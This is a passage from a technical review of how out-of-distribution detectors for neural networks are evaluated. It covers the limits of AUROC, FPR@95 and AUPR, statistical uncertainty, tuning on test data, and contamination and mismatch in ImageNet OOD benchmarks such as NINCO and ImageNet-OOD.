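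Hendrycks and Gimpel showed that AUROC stays the same if a developer switches the positive class from OOD to ID inputs and also reverses the sign of the score. This is because an OOD input has higher uncertainty than an ID input exactly when the ID input has higher confidence. Making only one of these changes turns an AUROC of 0.8125 into 0.1875, which can happen if a developer passes a confidence score to software that expects an uncertainty score.

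Which class counts as positive does matter for FPR@95, the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats ID inputs as positive, so its FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. *What Information Matters?* (2026) treats OOD inputs as positive, so its FPR@95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector rejects when it rejects 95% of OOD inputs.

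Two hypothetical detectors show how much these can differ. Detector A scores 80% of OOD inputs above every ID input and the other 20% below every ID input. Detector B gives all OOD inputs the same score, which is higher than the scores of 80% of ID inputs and lower than those of the other 20%.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| OOD inputs accepted when 95% of ID inputs are accepted | 20% | 100% |
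| ID inputs rejected when 95% of OOD inputs are caught | 100% | 20% |

Detector A's FPR@95 is 80 points better than detector B's under one convention and 80 points worse under the other. The two detectors have the same AUROC, but A would suit an operator who can tolerate few false alarms, while B would suit one who must catch nearly every unfamiliar input and has the staff to check a fifth of the familiar ones.

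From here on, FPR@95 means the share of OOD inputs accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. An operator can set that threshold using ID data alone. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) reports TPR5, the share of OOD inputs caught at a 5% false-alarm rate, which equals one minus FPR@95 as defined here. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) uses FNR@95 for the share of ID inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, and notes that earlier work called that quantity FPR@95.

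### What an AUROC below one half means

An AUROC well below the chance level of 0.5 means that the score carries information but ranks OOD inputs as more familiar than ID ones.

Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2020) report the clearest cases in *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples*. They trained single networks that output a distribution over possible predictions, and scored inputs by how spread out that distribution was. Most networks of this kind produce a more spread-out distribution for unfamiliar inputs, but they trained theirs to produce a sharply concentrated one. AUROC fell as low as 3.5%, and reversing the score would have given 96.5%. They expected the reversal because of how they had designed the training. A developer who discovers it only from the test results, and then flips the sign, has used the test set to design the detector.

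Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, found an unintended reversal in ensembles. They fine-tuned Mistral-7b, a language model with about seven billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. Retraining five full copies would have taken a lot of compute, so they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices. Each of the five members had about 3.4 million trainable parameters, roughly 0.05% of the total. They computed two scores, ensemble entropy and mutual information, over five answer letters and a sixth category for any other output.

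The experiments used three sets of questions: CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning, and the science and social-science parts of the exam collection MMLU. Each ensemble was trained on one set. Held-out questions from that set served as in-distribution data, and the other sets served as out-of-distribution data. After training on CommonsenseQA, AUROC was above 0.5 for both exam sets, though not close to 1. After training on the science questions, it was below 0.5. That ensemble's members were more uncertain about new science questions than about everyday or social-science questions, and they disagreed more about the science questions.

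Balabanov and Linander suggest that science questions are harder for this kind of model, and that the ensemble had already learned much about the other subjects in its original training. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. The science training set was also small, and they report that members quickly overfitted on the exam data. Under either explanation, the ensemble's uncertainty depended on how hard the questions were for it rather than on which set it was last trained on. The label "ID" is also less meaningful here than for a network trained from scratch, because Mistral-7b had already been trained on a vast amount of text before fine-tuning.

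### What averaging over pairs can hide

AUROC is an average over pairs, so it can conceal large differences between groups of inputs. Suppose a test has 900 easy OOD inputs, which have an AUROC of 0.98 against the ID set, and 100 hard ones, which have an AUROC of 0.60 against the same ID set. Every OOD input takes part in the same number of pairs, so the pooled AUROC is the weighted average:

0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.942

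Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a rough scale, which they called debatable, that rates an AUROC above 90% as "excellent" and puts the border between "poor" and "fail" at 60%. On this scale the pooled result is excellent, even though the detector barely beats chance on the hard inputs. With 100 easy inputs and 900 hard ones, the same detector would have an AUROC of 0.638. AUROC therefore depends on the mix of inputs in the test sets as well as the quality of the detector.

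The ID test set is also a mixture, of images that the network classifies correctly and images that it gets wrong. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) separated these two groups for single networks and measured AUROC for each against the same OOD images. They tested many detectors, including the largest softmax probability, a nearest-neighbour score that measures distance from the training images in the network's feature space, and GRAM, which uses statistics from many of the network's layers.

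| Score | Correct ID vs OOD | Misclassified ID vs OOD | Correct ID vs misclassified ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 90.72% | 67.70% | 84.75% |
| Nearest neighbours | 89.13% | 83.96% | 63.15% |
| GRAM | 89.67% | 89.66% | 50.03% |

The largest softmax probability does best on ID images that the network classifies correctly, and far worse on the ones it misclassifies. If a network classified 76% of its ID images correctly, the AUROCs for the two groups would combine to about 85%. If it classified 95% correctly, the combined AUROC would rise to almost 90%, even if the detector handled neither group any better. Entropy scores for ensembles also come from class probabilities, so they probably show the same effect, but Krumpl and colleagues tested no ensembles.

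Because AUROC uses only the order of scores, it also ignores the distance between them. AUROC is 1 if every ID input scores 0.50 and every OOD input scores 0.51, and it is still 1 if those scores are 0.1 and 0.9. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue that most people would rather deploy the detector with the wider gap, since a small error in its threshold does no harm.

They propose a metric that rewards a wide gap, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which requires scores between 0 and 1. AUTC is the average of the areas under two curves, the share of ID inputs flagged and the share of OOD inputs missed, each plotted against the threshold. The first area equals the mean ID score and the second equals one minus the mean OOD score, so AUTC is (1 + mean ID score − mean OOD score)/2. Lower is better, and AUTC is 0.495 for the narrow gap and 0.1 for the wide one.

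As Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge, AUTC has the disadvantage of depending on the scale of the scores. Squaring every score changes AUTC without changing which inputs a suitable threshold can separate. For an ensemble, mutual information typically spans a much smaller part of its possible range than entropy does, so entropy could get a better AUTC only because of scale. Nandy and colleagues also wanted to measure the gap between ID and OOD scores, and used the KL divergence between their distributions.

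### One threshold for every kind of input

Researchers usually report a separate AUROC for each OOD test set, which avoids the pooling problem. Each AUROC shows how well some threshold could separate that set from the ID set. But the best threshold may differ between sets, which is a problem because a deployed detector has to use one threshold for all inputs.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues show the consequence with ODIN, a single-network method that rescales the logits and slightly alters the image before taking the largest softmax probability. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, they set the threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of ID images, then used the same threshold on three OOD sets.

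| OOD test set | AUROC | OOD images missed |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet (objects) | 99.11% | 4.30% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 97.89% | 11.40% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.90% | 50.92% |

A detector with an AUROC of almost 90% missed half of the house numbers. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also chose the threshold using a separate OOD set, CIFAR-100. This reduced the misses on house numbers to 17.00% but raised false alarms on familiar images from 5% to 19.56%. AUROC stayed the same because changing the threshold did not change the detector's scores.

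### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

Test sets often contain similar numbers of ID and OOD inputs. In deployment, OOD inputs may be rare, and then most alarms can be false even if the detector works as well as it did in the test.

Suppose that, at a given threshold, a detector flags 5% of ID inputs and 40% of OOD inputs, and that 1% of 10,000 incoming images are OOD. The detector catches 40 of the 100 OOD images but also flags 495 of the 9,900 ID images, so only 40 of its 535 alarms, or 7.5%, are correct. If half of the images were OOD, 89% of its alarms at the same threshold would be correct.

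The share of alarms that are true is called precision. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) gives the general formula, where π is the proportion of positives, TPR the share of them caught and FPR the share of negatives flagged:

precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR]

The paper applies the formula to detectors of AI-generated images, a related task with the same arithmetic. If 1% of images are generated, an ensemble has a precision of 0.128, so nearly nine in ten of its alarms are false. One of the single detectors has a precision of 0.565. The ensemble's false-alarm rate was 9.4 times as high as that detector's, which greatly lowers precision when almost every image is genuine.

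AUROC does not depend on the proportion of OOD inputs, because it is computed over pairs that each contain one OOD input and one in-distribution input. The usual alternative that does depend on it is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). This curve plots precision against recall, the share of OOD inputs caught, as the threshold falls. One common estimate of the area sets the threshold at each OOD input's score in turn and averages the resulting precision values.

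The eight scores from the start of the section give precisions of 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/6, which average to an AUPR of 0.854. If each ID image appears ten times, there are 40 ID images and still four OOD ones. AUROC stays at 0.8125, but the precisions become 1, 1, 3/13 and 4/24, and AUPR falls to 0.599.

A random detector's AUROC is always 0.5, but its AUPR is about the proportion of positives in the test set, so Hendrycks and Gimpel printed the chance level next to each AUPR. Two of their single-network experiments had an AUROC of 95%. In one, photographs of scenes made up 67% of the test images, and AUPR with OOD as positive was 97%. In the other, unfamiliar news topics made up 7.2% of the test documents, and AUPR was 60%, which is lower but much further above chance. The detectors and data also differed, so the proportion of positives may not explain the whole gap in AUPR.

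An AUPR is therefore hard to interpret without the proportion of positives in the data. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) uses one OOD input for every five ID inputs throughout, so random guessing would score about 0.17. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for systems that learn by trial and error, describes a comparison in which about 67% of the data were positives, so an AUPR of 0.67 there would be no better than chance. The benchmark balances the two groups, which brings chance to about 0.5.

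Several papers, including *What Information Matters?*, recommend AUPR when OOD inputs are rare, arguing that AUROC is then too optimistic. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They analyse how each metric changes when a model corrects different mistakes, and conclude that AUPR is not generally better for comparing models on imbalanced data. They also find that AUPR can unduly favour improvements in subgroups where positives are more common.

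The optimism comes from misreading AUROC as a forecast of how many alarms will be true. AUPR can serve as one only if the test set has the same proportion of OOD inputs as the incoming data. An operator who can estimate the proportion in the incoming data can use the precision formula at the threshold the detector will use.

### How much another sample of images would change the result

Even a well-chosen metric is only an estimate from the images that happen to be in the test sets. For AUROC, a formula that Hanley and McNeil published in 1982 estimates the standard error, the typical amount by which the result would vary from one sample of images to another. Write A for the AUROC:

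SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n_OOD − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n_ID − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n_OOD × n_ID)

Here Q₁ is the probability that two random OOD inputs both score above the same ID input, and Q₂ is the probability that one OOD input scores above two random ID inputs. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as A/(2 − A) and 2A²/(1 + A). The formula includes these terms because pairs that share an image are not independent. For example, 16 OOD images and 71 ID images form 1,136 pairs, but one unusual OOD image affects 71 of them.

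Those sizes come from *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which used 71 normal test photographs of metal nuts and 16 with ink marks. For an AUROC of 0.70, Q₁ is 0.538 and Q₂ is 0.576. The three terms in the square bracket are 0.21, 0.73 and 6.05, and dividing their sum by 1,136 gives 0.0062. The standard error is the square root of this, about 0.08. A rough 95% interval therefore runs from 0.55, barely above chance, to 0.85.

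Anthony and colleagues also split the ink marks by colour, so each of their results for metal nuts depends on fewer than 16 OOD images. Their larger tests, with thousands of photographs of skin, are much less prone to this problem.

Collecting more ID images would hardly reduce the standard error. It would still be 0.074 with 7,100 ID images and the same 16 OOD images, but 0.025 with 710 ID images and 160 OOD images. The smaller set, which in practice is often the OOD set, limits the precision of the estimate. The formula also assumes that images are independent, but ten photographs of one metal nut are not, and they provide less information than photographs of ten different nuts.

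Two detectors that score the same images tend to make correlated errors, so comparing their separate confidence intervals can hide a real difference. A better method is to resample the images many times and measure how much the difference in AUROC varies.

### What changes when the networks are retrained

Hanley and McNeil's formula treats the trained networks as fixed. Retraining them from other random seeds changes the scores for the same images, and so changes the AUROC. Averaging over seeds reduces this variation but can't make up for a small test set. Anthony and colleagues averaged over 25 training runs. They varied which ID images they used for training and which for testing, but used the same few ink-marked nuts as the OOD images.

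Measuring this variation for an ensemble means training several complete ensembles, which takes more compute than most researchers have. Nandy and colleagues give most of their results as the mean and standard deviation of three trained models, but give no standard deviation for their deep ensemble. With CIFAR-10 as ID and Tiny ImageNet as OOD, mutual information had an AUROC of 87.8% for the ensemble and 88.1% ± 0.1 for Monte Carlo dropout. We can't tell from these figures whether a second ensemble would have reversed the order.

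Results also vary with the training recipe. The best evidence comes from Krumpl and colleagues, who applied 21 detectors to each of 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but each with a different recipe. Some recipes altered the training images, some added adversarial examples, some started by learning from images without labels, and some used longer and more elaborate schedules. The eight OOD test sets ranged from photographs similar to ImageNet's but of new classes to handwritten digits and synthetic patterns.

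In an analysis of variance, the category of OOD data accounted for 34.22% of the variation in AUROC. The interaction between network and detector accounted for the next largest share, 21.05%, meaning that a detector's advantage depended on which network it was attached to. This was far more than either the network or the detector explained by itself. Without the OOD sets closest to ImageNet, where all the detectors struggled, the interaction's share rose to 33.4%.

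So a detector's rank on one network is a poor guide to its rank on another. SCALE had the best average rank, at about fifth out of 21. Several methods, including SCALE, did best or nearly best on the original ResNet-50 recipe, and Krumpl and colleagues suspect that the methods' inventors tuned them to it. GRAM was steadier, losing an average of 1.74 points when the recipe changed, with a standard deviation of 3.24.

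More accurate classifiers did not reliably make better detectors. AUROC rose with accuracy up to the original recipe's 76.19%, then declined slightly among more accurate networks.

The study used one network per recipe, so it does not separate the effect of the recipe from that of the seed. Its percentages also describe single networks, but a deep ensemble may still show recipe effects, because its members share one recipe and averaging their predictions cannot cancel the effects they share.

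### Choosing the settings on the test set

Most detectors have settings, such as which layer of the network to use or how strongly to rescale the logits. For ensembles, these include the number of members, the length of training and the score itself. If a developer tries several settings on the OOD test set and reports the best result, it will tend to be too high, because the best result is usually partly due to luck.

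Suppose 20 settings all have a true AUROC of 0.70, and each measured value has a standard error of 0.08, as in the metal-nut example. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 20 would be about 0.85 on average. In practice, all the settings score the same images, so their errors are correlated and the bias is smaller. Larger test sets reduce the bias but don't eliminate it, because a setting can work well on one kind of OOD input and fail on others.

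Anthony and colleagues tried 3,795 configurations of 40 methods and report the best-performing setting of each. This is a reasonable way to measure how well a method can do, but it overestimates what a developer would achieve after fixing the settings in advance. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues cite a critique of the same practice in systems that answer questions about images, where tuning on OOD test data had inflated the published results.

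The usual remedy is to use a third set of data. Krumpl and colleagues tuned their detectors on a held-out validation set containing both ID and OOD images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold on either ID data alone or OOD data excluded from the final test, then keeping it for every OOD set. A validation set with OOD images still gives the developer a hint about what unfamiliar inputs look like, which helps more when the validation and test images are similar. Settings chosen on one OOD set may also work poorly on others. *No True State-of-the-Art?* finds no clear best method even when results are averaged over datasets, and suggests that researchers state what data a method may use, such as a few OOD examples for tuning.

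For ensembles, the easiest choice to overlook is the scoring formula. The same member predictions can be used to calculate ensemble entropy, average entropy, mutual information and several other scores with almost no extra computation. A researcher who computes them all on the OOD test set and then reports the best-performing one as "the ensemble" has tuned the detector on the test set, even if no numerical settings were changed.

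## When are the two test sets a fair match?

A developer can compute AUROC correctly on thousands of images and still misread the result, because AUROC measures how well the scores separate two collections of images, whatever makes those collections different. Suppose an ensemble trained on cats and dogs separates them from airplanes with an AUROC of 0.95. If the airplane photographs are also blurrier, the ensemble may be responding to the blur, and the developer cannot tell from the AUROC alone.

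The remedy is to use matched test sets, meaning an ID set and an OOD set that are alike in everything except the difference under test. For new-class detection, the class should change and the rest should stay the same. Several properties can easily differ by accident:

| Property | How a mismatch can affect the result |
|---|---|
| Class content | The OOD set contains some cats or dogs, which the detector is right to accept |
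| Image size and compression | Enlarging a small image blurs it, and heavy compression leaves blocky patterns |
| Cropping | The object fills the frame in one set and is small in the other |
| Collection method | The sets come from different cameras, websites or photographers |
| Difficulty | One set has clear, typical examples and the other has unusual ones |
| Objects per image | A photograph of a cat beside a dog can raise entropy although both classes are known |

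Some mismatches between the two test sets make detection trivial. *OpenOOD v1.5* leaves out LSUN-R and TIN-R, two sets from earlier work, because their images contain obvious artifacts.

A test set's difficulty is harder to judge than its image size. Krumpl and colleagues showed that the largest softmax probability works best on ID images that the network classifies correctly, so an ID set of unusually clear photographs will raise that detector's AUROC. *OpenOOD v1.5* sorts its ImageNet OOD test sets into near and far by how well existing detectors do on them, since the 1,000 ID classes are too varied to sort by label. AUROCs on the near sets are therefore low partly because those sets were classed as near for being difficult.

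The two sets don't have to be the same size, because AUROC is an average over pairs of one ID and one OOD image. *OpenOOD v1.5* compares 45,000 ID images with some OOD sets of fewer than 6,000. Making the sets the same size also wouldn't fix a mismatch in content, since copies of the blurry airplane photographs would be just as blurry.

### Familiar objects in the unfamiliar set

The most basic mismatch is an OOD set that contains ID classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023, *In or Out?*) looked for this contamination in the OOD sets commonly used with ImageNet-1K. They count an image as OOD only if it shows no object from any of the 1,000 ID classes, even in the background. They inspected 400 random images from each set and ignored the unclear ones.

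| OOD set | Content | Share of images showing an ID class |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Scenes | 59.5% |
| Species | Animals, plants and fungi | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K classes far from the ID classes | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K classes close to the ID classes | 41.6% |
| Textures | Patterned objects and surfaces | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K images that fooled a classifier | 20.2% |
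| OpenImage-O | Varied photographs | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | Plants | 2.5% |

ImageNet-1K is a subset of ImageNet-21K. A sample of 400 gives a margin of error of about five points, so the share is very likely above half for Places and Species, but it could be above or below half for SSB-easy.

Bitterwolf and colleagues distinguish two ways an OOD test set can be contaminated with ID content. In categorical contamination, the OOD class overlaps with an ID class. For example, Places has a class "hayfield" and ImageNet-1K has a class "hay". In incidental contamination, the classes are distinct but an image also shows an ID object. The "striped" class in Textures often shows zebras, and photographs of table knives may include a plate. Comparing lists of class names can reveal categorical contamination but not incidental contamination.

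Contamination would worsen the measured results of even a perfect detector. The detector would rank every true OOD image above every ID image, but it would treat the contaminating images like other ID images, with an AUROC of about 0.5. On Places, its measured AUROC would be 0.405 × 1 + 0.595 × 0.5 = 0.70. Its FPR@95 would be about 57%, because it would accept 95% of the contaminating images at the usual threshold. Contamination also shrinks the gaps between detectors, so two detectors with true AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.85 would differ by only 0.04 on this set.

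Contamination can also favour the weaker classifier. In one photograph, a flying fox (OOD) hangs in front of some oranges (an ID class). A Vision Transformer, the stronger classifier, confidently recognized the oranges, and the test counted this as a mistake. The weaker ResNet-50 was counted as correct because it predicted a squirrel monkey with low confidence. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their sample of Species, the Vision Transformer's FPR@95 fell by 25.6 points with the largest softmax probability and by 33.2 points with Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes.

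Contamination lowers AUROC and an accidental difference in appearance often raises it, so a test set with both faults can produce a believable, moderate score.

### How Bitterwolf and colleagues checked NINCO

As a replacement, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), which has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They first decided which classes were truly OOD, using Wikipedia, the taxonomy of the nature website iNaturalist, and WordNet, the dictionary-like database that supplies ImageNet's class names. An ID class can have several names, and they excluded anything that fitted even one. For example, the only scientific name listed for ImageNet's orangutan class is that of the Bornean species, but the class is also named "orangutan", which covers the Sumatran species, so they didn't count Sumatran orangutans as OOD.

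They then inspected every image themselves instead of hiring labellers. Nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind, so they displayed a Vision Transformer's top five predictions for each image. They removed an image if any part of an ID object was visible or if they were unsure. They also removed images in which the OOD object was missing, such as photographs of animal tracks.

NINCO is clean, but its sources don't match ImageNet's. Only one of its classes comes from ImageNet-21K, while 35 come from Species, seven from a food collection, and the rest from Flickr and elsewhere. Bitterwolf and colleagues also chose classes to be challenging and varied rather than at random, so an average over NINCO doesn't predict the error rate on the unfamiliar classes a system will meet. Error rates also vary widely between classes. A Vision Transformer with Mahalanobis distance was the best detector overall,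 yet it accepted as in-distribution 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which it often classified as sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which it confused with bagels.

They also made 17 sets of simple synthetic images, such as plain black ones, and copied the sizes and file formats of random ImageNet images so that size and format could not explain the results. Some detectors still failed. A ConvNeXt network combined with ViM, a score that uses both logits and internal features, accepted every black image as in-distribution. A detector can therefore miss a difference that is obvious to a person.

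### How ImageNet-OOD keeps the source the same

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky object that NINCO's mixed sources may introduce hidden covariate shifts that detectors can exploit. Their own set, ImageNet-OOD, contains 31,807 images from 637 classes, all taken from ImageNet-21K. The makers of ImageNet collected the images for both the 1K and 21K versions in the same way, which keeps differences in source small. The harder part was removing ID classes, and they did this in five steps:

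1. They removed the 1,000 ID classes and all broader or narrower ones. "Frozen dessert" had to go because it includes ice cream, an ID class.
2. They removed everything that WordNet files under "organism", where the hierarchy is unreliable. WordNet doesn't list cattle under "herbivore", for example, although the herbivore images include cattle.
3. This left 5,074 classes, and comparing each with all 1,000 ID classes would have meant over five million comparisons. They therefore considered only classes that share a direct parent with an ID class, as "coffee maker" does with "microwave". That cut the work to 13,831 pairs, from which they chose 1,000 visually distinct classes.
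4. They removed classes that might count as unfamiliar forms of a known class, like the cat shown to a network that has learned "animal" instead of "dog".
5. They examined the 1,000 images closest to ImageNet-1K in a network's feature space and removed lookalikes. "Aqualung" went because nearly all its images show scuba divers, an ID class.

The manual selection for ImageNet-OOD took 20 hours and the final review took six, which is less than 0.7 seconds for each of the 31,807 images. The review therefore can't have been as thorough as the inspection of NINCO, and some ID objects may remain in the backgrounds. Most organisms were also removed, so the set consists largely of objects and food. ImageNet-OOD is better matched by source than NINCO, but its content was checked less carefully.

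### Do detectors respond more to new classes or new appearance?

Yang and colleagues used ImageNet-OOD to test nine single-model detectors on 13 convolutional networks. Four of the detectors use only the logits, and the other five use features from the layer before the logits. The table gives AUROC for new-class detection, averaged over the networks, with ImageNet-OOD or OpenImage-O as the unfamiliar set. In the last column, the ID images come from ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys, cartoons and other renditions of 200 known classes.

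| Detector | ImageNet-1K vs OpenImage-O | ImageNet-1K vs ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R vs ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% |
| Largest logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | 36.3% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% | 35.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0% | 59.3% | 36.9% |
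| Mahalanobis distance | 76.0% | 64.8% | 37.8% |

On OpenImage-O, ASH-B beats the softmax baseline by 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, it is 0.3 points worse than the baseline, and no detector beats the baseline by more than 0.9 points. Yang and colleagues attribute the larger gains on OpenImage-O to covariate shift in that dataset. Among the images where the newer scores differed most from the baseline, they found that ViM tended to flag texture-like images and ASH-B tended to flag images containing text. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two datasets also contain different classes, which could account for some of the difference in gains.

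Every AUROC in the last column is below 50%, so the detectors usually rank a rendition of a known class as more unfamiliar than an ordinary photograph of a new one. The softmax baseline comes closest to chance. At the threshold where ViM rejects 75% of ImageNet-OOD, it also rejects 68.8% of the ImageNet-R images that the classifier classifies correctly, compared with 41.9% for the baseline.

A possible objection is that renditions simply lie further from ImageNet than the new classes do. To allow for this, Yang and colleagues measured each image's distance to the closest ImageNet-1K image, using features from a network trained without labels on other photographs. They divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 subsets each, grouping images at similar distances. They then scored the images with detectors attached to one ResNet-50 and computed each subset's AUROC against ImageNet-1K.

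AUROC rose with distance in both collections, but at similar distances ViM, Energy and ReAct detected ImageNet-R better than ImageNet-OOD. Straight lines fitted to the Energy results give an AUROC at zero distance of 0.850 to 0.874 for ImageNet-R and 0.755 to 0.779 for ImageNet-OOD (95% confidence intervals). For the softmax baseline, the two intervals overlapped. The comparison depends on the distance measure. Networks that learn without labels often learn to ignore changes of colour and cropping, so images at the same measured distance may not be equally different in appearance.

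Yang and colleagues argue that an untrained network with random parameters has no in-distribution, so detectors applied to it should have an AUROC of about 0.5. They applied seven detectors to five random ResNet-50 networks. The AUROC was about 0.5 for ImageNet-OOD, as expected, but above 0.5 for severely blurred ImageNet images and below 0.5 for noisy ImageNet images and ImageNet-R.

This is good evidence that simple image statistics can affect AUROC without any knowledge of classes. It doesn't explain the trained networks' results on ImageNet-R, because the untrained networks scored those images as more familiar and the trained ones scored them as less familiar. The ImageNet-OOD result suggests that the set matches ImageNet-1K in the simple statistics to which the untrained networks respond.

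The last example from Yang and colleagues is a photograph of an ostrich. The ResNet-50 classified it correctly with confidence near 100%, and confidence was still 98% after they zoomed in on the bird. The softmax baseline ranked the zoomed picture as more familiar than 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD images. Zooming lowered that figure from over 99% to 83.7% for Energy, and it fell to about 61% for ViM and ReAct. One image can't show how common the effect is, but it shows that cropping alone can change a score when the class and the prediction stay the same.

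Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They used CLIP, a model that places images and their descriptions in a shared feature space. By varying either the object or the style in written descriptions, they learned to split CLIP's features into a semantic half and a covariate half. They then graded ImageNet-21K images on eight levels of semantic shift and eight levels of covariate shift, according to their distance from the nearest ImageNet-1K image, and scored the graded images with detectors attached to one ResNet-50.

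For the largest softmax probability, AUROC rose by 5.59 points per level of semantic shift and fell by 1.95 points per level of covariate shift. Most other detectors behaved similarly, but GradNorm and RankFeat hardly responded to semantic shift. Long and colleagues conclude that semantic shift is the main factor for most detectors.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The images in ImageNet-21K vary little in style, whereas ImageNet-R consists of paintings and toys. When Long and colleagues generated images in more extreme styles, such as papercut, many detectors detected the images more easily as the style moved further from ImageNet's. One level of semantic shift also needn't be as large a change as one level of covariate shift, because the two scales have no common unit. The lowest semantic levels include near-duplicates of ID classes, such as "African bush elephant" beside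 "African elephant", so AUROC rises partly because this contamination disappears at higher levels. The results suggest that single-model detectors respond to new classes when appearance varies little, but that a strong change in style can affect them more than a change of class.

### Results for ensembles

Neither these three studies nor the main experiments of *OpenOOD v1.5* tested a deep ensemble. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) comes closest, testing ensembles on both kinds of shift with ImageNet validation images as ID. Its single-model baseline had an AUROC of 0.615 on mildly corrupted ImageNet images, 0.833 on severely corrupted ones, 0.958 on iNaturalist and 0.909 on OpenImages. A plain deep ensemble was a strong baseline when the OOD score was computed from the members' averaged prediction.

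The highest AUROCs on all four sets came from ensembles that the researchers had trained to disagree and scored by the diversity of the members' answers. These ensembles were less accurate classifiers than the single model, which had an accuracy of 85.4%. The ensemble that best detected semantic shift had an accuracy of 82.9%. The one that best detected covariate shift had an accuracy of 1.0%, so it is useless as a classifier, though it may separate two sets of images. The two semantic sets also come from different sources than ImageNet, so we can't tell from these results how much of the separation came from the new classes.

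On smaller images, *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) uses CIFAR-100 as the ID set and compares two OOD sets. CIFAR-10 comes from the same original collection as CIFAR-100, while SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. Split-Ensemble, a method designed for OOD detection, had an AUROC of 79.2% on CIFAR-10 and 81.2% on SVHN. A single network had 75.6% and 76.4%. Both scored only slightly higher on SVHN, which is surprising given how different house numbers look. But SVHN differs from CIFAR-10 in both its classes and its image source, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

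*Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes a test of deep ensembles on semantic shift in retinal scans, in which three ensemble scores did worse than two single-network methods. This is a reason not to assume that ensembles handle new classes better, but it doesn't show which cues they use. Applying several ensemble scores to ImageNet-OOD, ImageNet-R and the 100 subsets would answer that question more directly.

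### When changed appearance is the target

Yang and colleagues treat sensitivity to covariate shift as a fault, as does *OpenOOD v1.5*, which points out that a person sorting dogs from cars wouldn't call a blurry photo of a dog unknown. Others think detectors should catch covariate shift. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), for example, argues that they should because it can make a network's outputs unreliable.

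The full-spectrum results in *OpenOOD v1.5* partly support both sides. When corrupted images, renditions and a re-collected version of ImageNet joined the ID set, the softmax baseline's AUROC on near OOD fell from 76.02% to 60.79%. The classifier's accuracy on the ID images also fell, from 76.18% to 54.35%. The classifier therefore gets nearly half of the images that a detector is supposed to accept wrong, and an operator concerned with safety would want many of them flagged.

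Li and colleagues trained a network to be uncertain on a collection of OOD images, a method called outlier exposure. This improved the detection of new classes but made the classifier less accurate on known classes whose appearance had changed.

A test can serve either aim if it changes one thing at a time. A researcher can test sensitivity to blur by comparing sharp and blurred versions of the same cats and dogs, and sensitivity to new classes by comparing cats and dogs with airplanes at the same sharpness. *Face4FairShifts* (2025), a benchmark of face images, makes the choice between these aims explicit by counting changed appearance as OOD in one task and as ID in another. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues for also distinguishing between forms of covariate shift, because they carry different risks and call for different responses.

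### Benchmarks in use in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still rely heavily on the test sets that *OpenOOD v1.5* standardized:

| ID set | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 or ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

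SSB-hard, one of the two near-OOD sets for ImageNet, comes from the same source as the ID images but is heavily contaminated. The other, NINCO, is clean but comes from a different source. The benchmark averages the two AUROCs, which hides both problems.

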